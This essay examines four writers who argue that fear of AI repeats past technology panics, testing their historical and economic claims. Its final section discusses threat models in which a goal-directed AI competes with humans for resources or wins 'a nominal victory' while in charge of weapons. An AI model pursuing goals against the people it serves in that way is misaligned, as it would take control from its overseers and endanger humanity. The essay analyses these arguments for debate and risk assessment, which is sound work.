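# Jason Feifer, Louis Anslow, Adam Thierer and Marc Andreessen on AI as a Technology Panic

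## Who are the four writers, and what connects them?

Jason Feifer, Louis Anslow, Adam Thierer and Marc Andreessen write about technology and argue that much of the public fear of artificial intelligence (AI) repeats the fear that met earlier inventions. Feifer edits a business magazine, Anslow collects old newspaper warnings, Thierer is a policy analyst at a think tank, and Andreessen is a venture capitalist. All four use the argument from past panics. They reason that people once expected terrible things of the phonograph, the bicycle and the novel that mostly did not happen, so people who now expect terrible things of AI are probably exaggerating too.

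The argument is older than the AI boom. Feifer (2018) made it about smartphones and social media in *Why do we keep panicking over tech?*, a Washington Post article published four years before ChatGPT. He opened with the composer John Philip Sousa, who warned in 1906 that recorded music would turn the next generation into "human phonographs". Feifer conceded that present fears might prove right, but wrote that "the track record for technological fear-mongering is not strong". Thierer had been making a similar case about the internet since at least 2008. So when AI became widely reported, Feifer, Anslow and Thierer already had an explanation for the alarm.

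### The alarm of spring 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and much of the early worry was about copyright and students cheating. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, put the turning point in February 2023, when the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Their paper is a polemic against the warnings, but the events it lists are public record. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in Time that a pause was not enough and that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.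 On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

Thierer responded to the pause letter on 7 April in *On “Pausing” AI* (2023), a post for the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that campaigns against internet regulation. He wrote that an AI technopanic was growing faster than any he had covered in 31 years of technology policy. Andreessen's essay followed in June.

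### Four careers

Feifer has been editor in chief of Entrepreneur, an American magazine for current and aspiring business owners, since October 2016. Roush (2016), in *Entrepreneur magazine names new editor*, reported his promotion from executive editor and listed earlier jobs at Fast Company, Men's Health and Maxim. He still held the post in mid-2026, according to the magazine's staff page, *Jason Feifer*. He also wrote *Build for Tomorrow*, a book on finding opportunity in times of change, and gives paid talks to companies. In his *Press Kit*, he describes himself as "a nonstop optimism machine". His knowledge of AI comes from history and from business owners he meets. In *Entrepreneur’s Jason Feifer*, a 2026 podcast for the payroll company Paychex, he called AI "normal technology" and compared it to a microwave oven, a marvel that nobody uses for every meal.

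Louis Anslow compares new worries about technology with older ones. His author page at Freethink, an online magazine, describes him as a "writer and technologist" and the author of the Pessimists Archive, but lists no employer or academic post. In one Freethink article, he compares fears about Twitter with fears about telegrams in the 1850s. In another, he draws a lesson for regulating AI-made images from an American attempt to ban fake photographs in 1912. In a third, he asks whether today's AI rules will look as dated as the period when American officials treated the Mac computer as a munition. In July 2024, the Daily Beast, an American news site, published his article on how deepfakes (AI-made fake video or audio of real people) had not destroyed democracy, with a "yet" in the headline.

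Thierer has spent his career in Washington policy institutes. *Articles by Adam Thierer* lists him as a senior fellow in technology and innovation at the R Street Institute, which favours free markets and limited government. Before that he did research at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and headed the Progress & Freedom Foundation. He also ran the Cato Institute's work on telecommunications and held a fellowship in economic policy at the Heritage Foundation. These institutions are libertarian or conservative, and in his work for them he has steadily opposed new rules for digital technology. In 2023, for example, the New York Times printed his reply to Senators Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren, who wanted a new federal regulator for the digital economy. He has written far more about AI policy than the other three have.

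Andreessen is the only one of the four who became known for building technology. He co-wrote Mosaic, an early web browser, co-founded the browser company Netscape, and in 2009 co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z. The firm invests in AI companies, so he has money at stake in how governments treat them. His main statement on AI is *Why AI Will Save the World*, which he published on the firm's website in June 2023. In it he calls the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation", responds to a list of feared risks one by one, and describes the public conversation as full of "hysterical fear and paranoia".

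### What "moral panic" and "technopanic" mean

Neither term began with these writers. The phrase "moral panic" appeared in print as early as 1830 in a different sense, but the modern concept comes from the sociologist Stanley Cohen. In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), he studied how Britain reacted to two rival youth groups, the mods and the rockers. In his account, a moral panic begins when people come to see a person, group or condition as a threat to society's values. The mass media then present the threat in a simplified, stereotyped form, while editors, bishops and politicians oppose it and accredited experts offer diagnoses and remedies. Some panics pass and survive only in folklore, while others lead to new laws.

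Two later sociologists, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, turned this into a set of criteria. The most important is disproportion, meaning that public concern exceeds what the objective harm would justify. Calling fear of AI a moral panic therefore assumes a judgment about how large the danger is, and that judgment needs separate support. A researcher could compare newspaper stories about mods and rockers with the actual damage, but nobody can yet do the same for AI's worst feared effects, which lie in the future.

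"Technopanic" is much younger. Marwick (2008), in *To Catch a Predator?*, presented the word as her own coinage for moral panics over contemporary technology. Alice Marwick was then a doctoral student at New York University, and she had two American cases. One was the scare over online pornography in the mid-1990s, and the other was the fear that sexual predators were finding children through the social network MySpace. She gave technopanics three features:

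- They focus on new media.
- They treat young people's use of those media as a sickness.
- They end in attempts to control the young, or the companies that make the product.

She accepted that both scares had "roots in legitimate concerns" and said the extent of the harm was not her main subject. She focused instead on the legislation, which she thought was an extraordinary response that masked the underlying problem.

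Thierer adopted the term within months. In *Technopanics and the Great Social Networking Scare* (2008), a post for the Technology Liberation Front, he quoted Marwick at length and called her essay "a masterpiece". He saw the pornography case as a complete example of the pattern, in which bad numbers led to alarmed coverage and then to bad law. Time magazine had run a cover story in 1995 that relied on a study putting the pornographic share of online images at 83.5 percent. Scholars promptly discredited the study, but Congress still passed a ban on "indecent" online content, which the courts later struck down.

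In the law review article *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, Thierer (2013) defines a technopanic as "an intense public, political, and academic response" to the emergence or use of media or technologies, "especially by the young". He presents it as a kind of moral panic in which people fear the technology itself as well as the content it carries. He adds that the effort to demonize and then control a technology distinguishes a true panic.

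Read literally, this definition would also fit an intense response to a technology that really is dangerous, because it doesn't require the response to be mistaken. Thierer covers exaggeration with a second concept, threat inflation, which means rhetoric that makes a possible harm look much larger than the evidence supports. He calls it the device "most crucial to all technopanics". So the case that AI fears are a technopanic depends on showing inflation claim by claim, not just on showing that the alarm is intense.

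The definition has also broadened. When Weiss-Blatt and colleagues applied it to AI in 2024, they quoted the 2013 wording without its last four words, "especially by the young". The cut makes sense, because a letter from computer scientists about human extinction has little to do with what teenagers do online, and Thierer had already noted in 2013 that some panics concern privacy or security instead of children. Still, two of Marwick's three features disappear or change beyond recognition when the term is applied to the pause letter instead of MySpace. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also caution, in a line that is easy to miss among their examples of extreme rhetoric, that calling the response a technopanic "does not mean that the underlying technologies are harmless".

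Andreessen defines a moral panic more bluntly, as "a social contagion" that persuades people a new technology will destroy the world, or society, or both, and he considers it irrational by nature. He grants that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes and that a panic may grow from a legitimate concern, but he complains that hysteria makes the serious concerns harder to deal with. Feifer mostly says "technophobia" or "panicking" and offers no formal definition.

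### The Pessimists Archive and the links among the four

The strongest connection is the Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old newspaper and magazine warnings about technologies that were then new. It began as a Twitter feed and a podcast. In the 2018 article, Feifer called Anslow "my collaborator" and said they had spent years reading "vintage doomsaying" about dozens of innovations for the podcast.

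The podcast later changed its name to Build For Tomorrow, for a commercial reason that Feifer explains in *What I Learned When I Changed My Brand*. Fans recommended the show to friends, who refused to listen because "it sounds like a bummer", and an audience survey confirmed that the name put people off. Feifer had thought he was making a history show, but he also learned from the survey that listeners valued it because it made them feel more resilient about the future. His undated account puts the launch four years earlier. Since he and Anslow had already spent years on the show by November 2018, the change probably came around 2020 or 2021. The show seems to have ended soon after. The latest episode listed at Podbean's *Build For Tomorrow* is dated 14 March 2023, eight days before the pause letter, and announces a different podcast.

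Anslow kept the name Pessimists Archive. Freethink credits him alone as the project's author, and The Daily Beast's *Louis Anslow* calls him its curator. He now also publishes it as a newsletter. In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen wrote that every important new technology, "from electric lighting to automobiles to radio to the Internet", had set off a moral panic, and he cited the work of "the fine folks at Pessimists Archive" as evidence. By then the project was Anslow's, though it was built partly on his years with Feifer.

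Feifer and Andreessen are connected more directly. Feifer was a guest on a New Year episode of the podcast of Andreessen's firm, a16z, probably in January 2023, and the firm described him as a student of how people resist change. That September, he cited Andreessen on stage at an event held by the human resources company TriNet, which published the conversation as *Change Is Inevitable and So Is AI. Are You Ready?* (2023). He borrowed Andreessen's idea that the order in which technology spreads has reversed. In this account, expensive inventions such as the computer started with government before the internet, then moved down through large companies and small ones to consumers. Now anyone can try ChatGPT at once, small firms follow, and large firms and governments come last because they have committees and compliance rules.

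The borrowing is modest and has nothing to do with panic. In the same talk, Feifer explained the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does must be taken from a worker. Andreessen had relied on the same concept three months earlier, but it is standard textbook economics, and either man could have learned it anywhere.

Thierer is the outlier, with no known collaboration or citation between him and the other three, although he publishes so much that a passing reference would not be surprising. He came to the subject separately, through academic work on moral panics and two decades of fights over internet law.

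These four writers are a camp only in a loose sense. They share a way of arguing, and three of them share a body of evidence, but they have no known common organisation, joint statement or programme. Feifer and Anslow built up the historical collection together and Andreessen cites it, so the agreement among these three about the historical pattern is closer to one finding than to three. Thierer's support is more independent, at least on the history of media scares.

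They also write for different people. Feifer talks to business owners, who want to know whether to try a new tool now, and Anslow writes for general readers. Thierer writes for legislators and their staff. He published an early piece on "techno-panics" in 2009 in the magazine of the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative association of state lawmakers, and in 2023 he spoke on a panel about AI regulation at the Brookings Institution, after opening remarks by the congressman Ted Lieu. Andreessen addresses the technology industry, and says in the essay that he expects many of his readers there to disagree with him. The tone varies accordingly. Andreessen calls the movement worried about AI risk a "cult". When the TriNet host remarked that people were still worried about AI taking creative jobs, Feifer agreed that they should be and said he wanted to bring more of them into the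 conversation.

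## Why do they think people keep fearing new technology, and does the history prove it?

Feifer, Anslow, Thierer and Andreessen all attribute the fear of new technology mainly to habits of thought that make change look worse than it is and to people who profit from alarm, rather than to the danger itself.

### How people misjudge change

In his 2018 article, Feifer argues that people expect an invention to replace what came before, when the two usually coexist. In the 1920s, a dean at Princeton complained that the car was eroding morals because young people could now drive somewhere other than church on Sundays. Feifer replies that people drive to church and to other places. He also thinks people mistake a new form for a new thing. Older people who see teenagers texting instead of calling fear that communication is dying, although in his view only its form has changed.

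His book *Build for Tomorrow* adds loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. People facing a change can see what they are about to lose, but not yet what will replace it. The book divides the response to change into four phases: panic, adaptation, a new normal, and "wouldn't go back", when people value the new arrangement too much to give it up. These phases describe changes that people came to welcome, and none covers a change that people try and then reverse. Anslow (2023) similarly writes in *Robots Have Been About to Take All the Jobs for 100 Years* that people can easily picture someone losing a job to a machine, but struggle to picture jobs that nobody has invented yet. He also notes that fear of automation tends to rise in a slump, when people want a culprit for hardship they can't otherwise explain.

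None of this explains why each generation fails to learn from the one before. In a 2020 episode of the Pessimists Archive podcast, Feifer put that question to Amy Orben, a Cambridge researcher who had written her doctorate on social media and teenagers. While finishing it she had found a 1941 article in a paediatrics journal about children addicted to radio crime serials, and recognised the conversation she had been having for three years. She then described what she calls the Sisyphean cycle of technology panic:

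1. A new technology changes how some group behaves, usually children.
2. People connect the change with an existing worry, as Americans in the 1950s connected pinball with juvenile delinquency.
3. Politicians take up the cause, because a manufacturer is an easier target than inequality or their own policies.
4. Money flows to scientists, who treat the technology as unprecedented and need years to agree, so the press reports their early drafts as settled findings.
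5. A newer technology arrives, attention moves on, and the cycle starts again.

Orben had some evidence that the alarm about screens was too strong. She and a co-author reanalysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use made less than half a percent of difference to their wellbeing.

Her cycle fits screens better than it fits AI. The people who warned of extinction in 2023 included researchers who had helped build the technology, and specialists had worried about thinking machines since the 1940s, long before public alarm could bring them grants. In the episode, Feifer asked two guests what people would fear in five to ten years, and both correctly named AI. One of them was Kevin Roose, who had spent that morning trying out GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. Less than three years later, Roose helped start the panic he had predicted when he published his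 unsettling conversation with Microsoft's chatbot.

### Who gains from alarm

In his 2018 article, Feifer also blames protectionism. Cab drivers in 18th-century England did good business in the rain, so they mocked the umbrella as effeminate. The American dairy industry attacked margarine, which was cheaper than butter, soon after it arrived in the 1870s.

Anslow puts much more weight on self-interest. McBride's *The only AI fear to take seriously* introduces an interview in which Anslow presents "Three P's" meant to predict every technology panic in history. The Rational Optimist Society, which publishes the podcast, instead describes four archetypes in *Why The Ruling Class Fears AI (And It's a Good Thing)*, and says that elites drive panics whenever a technology threatens the status quo. McBride's later *Meet the 7 deadly cynics that kill tech* has seven groups. According to the Society's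 *Why the AI Panic is a Lie (And It's a Good Thing)*, they range from politicians to protectionists, and Anslow thinks the present hysteria is about power, not safety. He also blames fiction and memory. He describes a "Frankenstein fallacy" and, in Tracinski's *Luddite Populism*, a "Black Mirror fallacy", named after a dystopian television series, and a bias that makes people nostalgic for a past that never existed.

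Some politician or threatened trade has opposed nearly everything, including products that really were harmful. A scheme that explains every panic in history by pointing to such opponents therefore reveals little about whether the critics of AI are right. The defenders have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI, Pessimists Archive thanks supporters who back it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress", and the 2020 podcast credited the Charles Koch Institute with part of its funding.

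Thierer's theory is the broadest of the four. His 2013 law review article combined several causes: generational differences, nostalgia, the media's appetite for bad news, rivalry between industries, and the snobbery of intellectuals. He added the third-person effect, which is people's tendency to think that media harm others more than themselves. The 2024 primer on AI that he co-wrote concentrates on the press. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues describe coverage of AI in 2023 as a contest in which each outlet tried to outdo the last, until Time put "The End of Humanity" on its cover. They also list telltale signs of technopanic in a piece of writing:

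- quasi-religious language about godlike machines or the end times
- repeated allusions to films such as *The Terminator*, together with sympathy for violence or uprisings against the machines
- calls for sweeping controls, up to military action
- silence about what those controls would cost

The last of these is a fair test of an argument, because a proposal that ignores its own downsides is a bad one. The others mostly identify a lurid style, which a writer can also use to describe a real danger. The primer accepts that many critics of AI argue calmly.

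Andreessen's account is the harshest. In his essay for a16z, he suggests that AI developers who warn about their own work are boasting of its importance. He supports this with a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." He says that professional safety researchers are paid to be pessimistic. He also compares the whole movement to millenarian apocalyptic cults, which expect a total transformation of society that only the devout will bring about or survive. He quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and adds his own words in brackets, identifying the transformation as the arrival of AI and the "dramatic events" as bans and airstrikes.

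With insertions of that kind, the definition would fit many movements, and it nearly fits Andreessen's own essay, in which he too expects AI to change everything and calls its spread a moral duty. Oppenheimer is also an odd example, because nuclear weapons were dangerous however he felt about helping to make them. Andreessen half admits the weakness when he writes that it isn't enough to identify people and impugn their motives. He then argues that AI is only mathematics and code and cannot want anything.

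### John Philip Sousa and the phonograph

Sousa's 1906 essay against recorded music is a good test because more than a century has passed and Feifer has drawn lessons for AI from it. Sousa feared that mothers would leave lullabies to the machine and that children would grow up without soul or expression. He also expected people to stop learning instruments once a machine could play for them. In his 2023 talk for TriNet, Feifer said that "the exact opposite happened" and that recorded music inspired more people to make their own.

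He is right about the soulless children, but the evidence on instruments is more mixed. American piano production peaked in 1909, three years after the essay, and by the early 1920s more than half of new pianos were player pianos, which needed no pianist. Families did make less music around the piano at home. But generations of blues, country and rock guitarists learned from records without ever having a lesson. Nobody has a reliable count of amateur musicians before and after the phonograph, so "the exact opposite" is too strong.

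Professional musicians had a harder time. Cinemas switched to sound film from 1927, and within a few years roughly 20,000 American theatre musicians lost their jobs. In his history of automation fears, Anslow acknowledges that recorded sound had a "visible impact on musicians" in the 1930s and seemed to confirm the wider worry about automation. Sousa also complained that composers earned nothing from records or piano rolls, and Congress gave them a royalty in 1909. Because that part of his complaint was remedied, the rest is easier to laugh at now. Feifer's 2018 article ends happily with Sousa eventually allowing his music to be recorded, but it gets the order of events wrong. The United States Marine Band made records for Columbia in 1890, when Sousa was its director.

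Feifer told the TriNet audience a second story about musicians. In the 1940s their union, led by James Petrillo, went on strike over jobs lost to records and radio. According to Feifer, nobody performed or recorded, which left room for singers, guitarists and other outsiders to experiment, "and thus became the rise of rock and roll". He spoke from memory and invited people to check his account.

The strike stopped less than he said. From August 1942 union members refused to make commercial records, and the last big companies settled in November 1944. Bands still played in dance halls and on the radio. Most singers did not belong to the union, so they kept recording, with choirs in place of orchestras. The strike probably helped them displace the big bands, as did conscription, petrol rationing and a wartime tax on nightclubs. Rock and roll reached a mass audience only in the mid-1950s, and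 it grew mainly out of rhythm and blues and country music. The strike may have helped rock and roll a little, but calling it the cause goes well beyond the evidence.

Feifer's lesson for AI is that writers and artists who withdraw in protest will only be left behind. The strike partly supports him, because bandleaders did lose ground to singers. But the record companies also agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a fund for unemployed musicians, so the players who withdrew gained something. Feifer also takes the phonograph as evidence that machines will not turn people into passive consumers, since "it would have already happened". The comparison with AI is weakest on this point, because a phonograph could only repeat what a musician had already played, whereas a generative AI system can produce a new song on request. That makes Sousa's question of why anyone would bother to learn harder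 to dismiss.

### The argument from past panics

The podcast made its general case in its first episode. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019), a hostile review, quotes the opening manifesto, which recalls that people came to love the phone, the bicycle and the novel and asks, "Why can't we trust our own history?" Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. When earlier technologies were new, people warned that they would do grave harm.
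2. Those warnings nearly always proved false or greatly exaggerated.
3. Today's warnings about AI resemble the earlier ones.
4. So today's warnings about AI are probably false or greatly exaggerated.

Old clippings clearly show that people have long feared new technology, including thinking machines. Atkinson, in *The Robots Are Coming*, quotes a 1953 article about "a horde of mechanical men" invading civilisation. In a lecture at Gresham College, the economist Daniel Susskind traces bursts of anxiety about automation back about 250 years. Yet Susskind (2025) also calls today's worry about work understandable, so a person can accept this history without concluding that fear of AI is just another panic.

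The second step depends on which warnings go into the sample. Feifer wrote in 2018 that he and Anslow had studied warnings about "dozens of innovations now taken for granted". People take an innovation for granted only if it turned out tolerably well, so that method leaves out the disasters from the start. Two of the missing cases are well documented:

- **Leaded petrol.** In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the lead additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. Alice Hamilton of Harvard and Yandell Henderson of Yale warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban in 1926, and drivers burned leaded petrol for another half century. It damaged the brains of children around the world. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.
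- **Asbestos.** Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain regulated the dust in 1931 but did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999, and thousands of British people still die each year from past exposure.

Sometimes one technology attracts both foolish and sound warnings. Andreessen includes the car in his list of moral panics. The Princeton dean's worry about Sunday mornings looks quaint, but people in the 1920s also warned that cars would kill pedestrians, and road crashes now kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide.

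Nobody seems to have systematically counted past predictions of catastrophe, though some people who take the danger of AI seriously have asked for a dataset of them. It would record whether the builders of a technology were among those who feared it, and whether the warning stood up to scrutiny at the time. Such a list would contain evidence for both sides. In the early 2000s, technically trained people warned that self-copying molecular machines might consume the living world, and some called for strict international controls. Engineers never came close to building such machines. That false alarm resembles the fear of AI much more closely than complaints about novels do.

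Even a fair count would miss the warnings that led people to prevent the harm. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer is now recovering. Someone who looked only at the outcome might call the warning a panic. Roose made the same point to Feifer in 2020, saying that years of criticism of Facebook and YouTube would lead the next social networks to plan for hate speech much earlier.

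The hardest question is whether AI resembles the bicycle, as the third step requires. Anslow's *The Original AI Doomer* (2023) offers a much closer precedent in Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949 Wiener warned that machines would do what people told them to, even when people should have asked for something else. Ten years later he said that machines might come to dominate people, as the novelist Samuel Butler had predicted in the 1860s, and that their rapid advance had made the danger greater. Anslow concludes that Wiener's prophecies failed like Butler's, and adds ironically that "this time - like last time - it is different".

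Wiener's forecast of mass unemployment failed, but his warning about domination was conditional. He said the catastrophe would come nearer as machines operated "at a higher and higher psychological level", and the computers of his lifetime never reached a level that could test this. A reader raised this objection under Anslow's post, writing that earlier thinkers had underestimated how hard the task was and that the machines are only now getting close. Other old warnings remain relevant. Fortune's *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (2024) revisits an article in which the journalist Gilbert Burck feared that computers would tempt managers to hand over important decisions, including moral ones. Fortune considers that this risk applies as much now as it did then.

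The familiar reply that people have always said "this time is different" does not show that nothing is ever different, even though those people were often wrong. A reader commenting at Transformer, an AI news site, argues that machines which make human thinking less scarce are not just another labour-saving device, so historical analogy is a poor guide to them. Some people have changed sides, including Borretti (2026), who used to believe that automation had always been good. *The Education of a Doomer* explains how he went from excitement about AI to extreme concern.

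The historical record also could not include a technology that wiped out humanity, because nobody would be left to read it. Our survival so far is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears, though this gives no positive reason to expect extinction.

The conclusion is also only about what is probable. Suppose 19 out of 20 past alarms were false and AI is a typical case. A one in twenty chance of harm wouldn't justify banning the bicycle, but most people would find a one in twenty chance of extinction intolerable. Feifer allows that today's fears may turn out to be justified, and Andreessen says that a moral panic doesn't mean there is nothing to worry about. Slow Boring's *The techno-optimist's fallacy* accuses Andreessen of believing that worry about new technology is never warranted, but it is criticizing his later "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". His 2023 essay on AI avoids the mistake,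 at least in principle.

False alarms can do harm, which is the best reason to take the archive seriously. In a guest post in Anslow's newsletter, *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?*, McKenzie (2023) compares Eliezer Yudkowsky with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in 1968 that overpopulation would bring mass famine, but food production outpaced population. McKenzie blames ideas like Ehrlich's for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. He also asks by what date Yudkowsky would admit to being wrong, which is a fair question for anyone who predicts catastrophe without giving a date.

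People who dismiss fears of new technology have also been wrong many times. In November 2026 the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman used their own argument from track records against them in an article titled "Yes, you should panic about AI". One failed reassurance came from the 1926 committee on leaded petrol. Another came from Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who answered Wiener in 1960. Anslow quotes him as saying that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Yet a year earlier Samuel had reported that a computer could learn to play draughts better than the person who programmed it.

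Forecasters have underrated computers as well as overrating them. In 1946 Viscount Mountbatten told the world's newspapers that an electronic brain might one day play "a rather mediocre game of chess" (Oxford University Press, 2018). Anslow (2024) names this kind of error in *The Franklin Fallacy, Why We Misjudge New Technologies*, where he criticises people who judge an invention by its early limits. He cites Benjamin Franklin's reply to someone who asked what use a balloon was, "What good is a newborn baby?" Anslow was defending the promise of new technology, but people can underrate its dangers in the same way, as anyone did who dismissed Wiener's warning because the computers of 1959 were feeble.

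## Which dangers of AI do they take seriously?

In his 2023 essay for a16z, Andreessen lists five risks that people fear from AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, and help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the last, and adds one of his own, that China will dominate AI. Thierer worries about autonomous weapons and about governments controlling computing. Feifer's concerns are closer to daily business, such as lost work and false answers. Anslow has said the least about which dangers are real.

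### Jobs

Feifer and Andreessen both say the fear of mass unemployment rests on the lump of labour fallacy, the belief that there is only a fixed amount of work to do. Andreessen argues that when a machine lets a firm make the same goods with less labour, the price falls, and customers spend what they save on other things, which somebody has to make. He adds that wages rise too, because a worker with better tools produces more and some employer will pay for that. Feifer told the TriNet audience that the same mistake lies behind the fear of immigrants, who take jobs but also create them by buying things.

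The amount of work is certainly not fixed. It doesn't follow that it grows, least of all in the trade that gets the machine. Suppose a product needs *a* hours of labour per unit and its price falls in line with *a*. Suppose also that demand has a price elasticity of *e*, which means that a price cut of 1 percent raises sales by about *e* percent. Sales then vary as *a*^(−*e*). Employment in the trade is sales times *a*, so it varies as *a*^(1−*e*). If a machine halves *a*, the outcome depends entirely on *e*:

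| Price elasticity *e* | Sales | Employment in the trade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 |

One of Feifer's stories depends on *e* being above 1. Lawyers at a firm he visited feared that ChatGPT would write motions faster and so cut their billable hours, but their chief executive hoped to use the spare time to serve people who couldn't afford a lawyer before. That may work, because many people who need legal help go without it. Feifer also illustrates his weekly newsletter with the image generator DALL·E 2, and says this takes no job from an illustrator because he couldn't have paid one anyway. That is true, but this adds illustrations without adding work for illustrators.

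Andreessen could reply that the model covers only one trade. When *e* is 0.5, customers spend 29 percent less on the product, and that money can create jobs elsewhere. History mostly supports this. Susskind shows that unemployment in Britain has gone up and down since 1760, but machines haven't caused lasting mass unemployment. But the new jobs may go to other people, in other towns, a generation later. The economist Paul Krugman writes that predictions of mass unemployment have been mostly wrong, "but not always, and not for all workers". He thinks workers were clearly benefiting from the Industrial Revolution by the late 19th century, but is much less sure that they benefited in the early decades.

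Feifer's main historical example comes from those decades. He said machines took over the knitting of plain socks, and knitters who had lost that work turned to more inventive things, including Fair Isle sweaters. "What we ended up with was better," he said. He also acknowledged that machines had put people out of work, and said, "I don't want to dismiss it."

The story began much earlier than he suggests. The World Economic Forum's *Automation anxiety dates back to the late 16th century* (2020) repeats the tale that Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine to protect the "young maidens" who lived by knitting. According to the technology news site Silicon Republic, the machine put nobody out of work and led to more jobs. Tens of thousands of people in the English Midlands did come to earn their living on such machines. But in 1811 some of these workers, facing low pay and competition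 from shoddy goods, became the first Luddites when they began smashing the machines.

Feifer may be right that machines pushed knitters towards finer work, but he gives no idea how many made a decent living from it. In Shetland, the home of Fair Isle knitting, a government inquiry in 1872 heard that merchants were paying women knitters in tea and cloth instead of money.

His other example works against his argument. He opened the talk with the bubonic plague, which by his account killed up to 60 percent of Europeans and let the surviving serfs demand pay, because lords had to compete for them. The serfs gained because labour had become scarce, whereas a machine that does people's work makes labour more plentiful.

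Anslow wrote in Pessimists Archive in 2023 that the debate is about "how fast [technology] will take [jobs] and how many it will create", not whether it will take them. That concedes a good deal, since a fast enough loss hurts people even if new jobs arrive later. His project also treats the fear of job loss as a danger. Freethink's *Albert Einstein said automation caused the Great Depression. It didn’t*, a Pessimists Archive column, accuses Einstein and the economist John Maynard Keynes of the lump of labour fallacy. It also suggests that such talk deepened the slump by making unemployment feel permanent, so that people spent less. That worry is reasonable and draws on work by the economist Robert Shiller. But the charge against Keynes is unfair, because he called technological unemployment "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and expected people to end up richer.

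Anslow was still drawing such parallels in October 2026, when he wrote a Pessimists Archive post comparing the present with 1976, the year of the first computer proof to divide mathematicians. But people devised that proof, and the computer worked through the cases. A system that devises the proof itself competes with mathematicians much more directly.

Thierer (2023) warns in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* that restricting a technology until a regulator approves it has hidden drawbacks, including fewer job opportunities.

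The public is still worried. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) cites a survey in which the average American saw a 22 percent chance of losing their job within five years, higher than during the financial crisis of 2007–09. The article also says that mass unemployment caused by AI would be unprecedented. Economists disagree about what to expect. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* says AI could either bring back middle-skill jobs that computers destroyed or put whole sectors out of work, as the mechanised mills did.

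Call centres are an obvious place to watch, because chatbots can do much of the same work. If chatbots cut the labour needed per call by 10 percent and *e* is 0.5, the model predicts that employment will fall by about 5 percent. A drop in demand unrelated to AI could have the same effect, so a fall of that size would not be enough to show that chatbots were the cause. The workers who left might also find new jobs only at lower pay, which Andreessen's account of ever-rising wages doesn't consider.

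Andreessen also addresses the hardest case, in which AI can do all existing human work. He argues that productivity would then soar, prices would drop almost to zero, and entrepreneurs would hire "as many people and AI as they could" to meet the new demand. If AI took over that work too, he says, the cycle would repeat until it led to "a material utopia".

The weak point is the word "people", because an entrepreneur has no reason to hire a person if AI does the new job as well for less. Somebody with no income can't buy even very cheap things. A reader commented on Anslow's history of job fears, "We're the horse now." Horses lost their work even though the demand for transport was not fixed. Americans kept about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, although they were moving more people and goods than ever.

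Unlike horses, people can own shares and vote, so they might live well on AI's output without wages. Borretti doubts that this would last. Factory workers can sabotage machines and truck drivers can shut down deliveries, but people without jobs would lose that leverage, and a state has little reason to support people who have neither economic nor political power. Andreessen answers fears of inequality by arguing that the owners of a technology get richest by selling it to everybody, as Tesla did when it moved from sports cars to cheaper models. His argument explains why everyone will be able to use AI, but not what people without work would live on.

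### Extinction

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". His argument has three steps:

1. Animals and people have drives because billions of years of evolution prepared them to compete for survival.
2. AI did not evolve. It is mathematics and code that people build, own and control.
3. So AI has no goals, and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

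The conclusion doesn't follow, because evolution is only one way to produce goal-directed behaviour. A chess program is not alive and presumably doesn't want anything in the way a person does. It still chooses moves that lead towards checkmate and looks for another route when its opponent blocks one. The opponent has to deal with those moves whether or not the program feels anything. Jack Clark, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, similarly says in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) that whether AI systems are sentient is "not load-bearing at all" for his concern. He is frightened because something complex is happening inside them that nobody can fully explain or predict.

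A machine also doesn't have to hate people to be dangerous. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy argued that humans control the planet, and chimpanzees don't, because intelligence lets people achieve their goals. A more intelligent machine with almost any goal would have a use for resources that people need. Norbert Wiener worried about the same thing in the 1940s. In a passage that Anslow quotes in Pessimists Archive, Wiener feared that a machine in charge of weapons might win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything its owners cared about.

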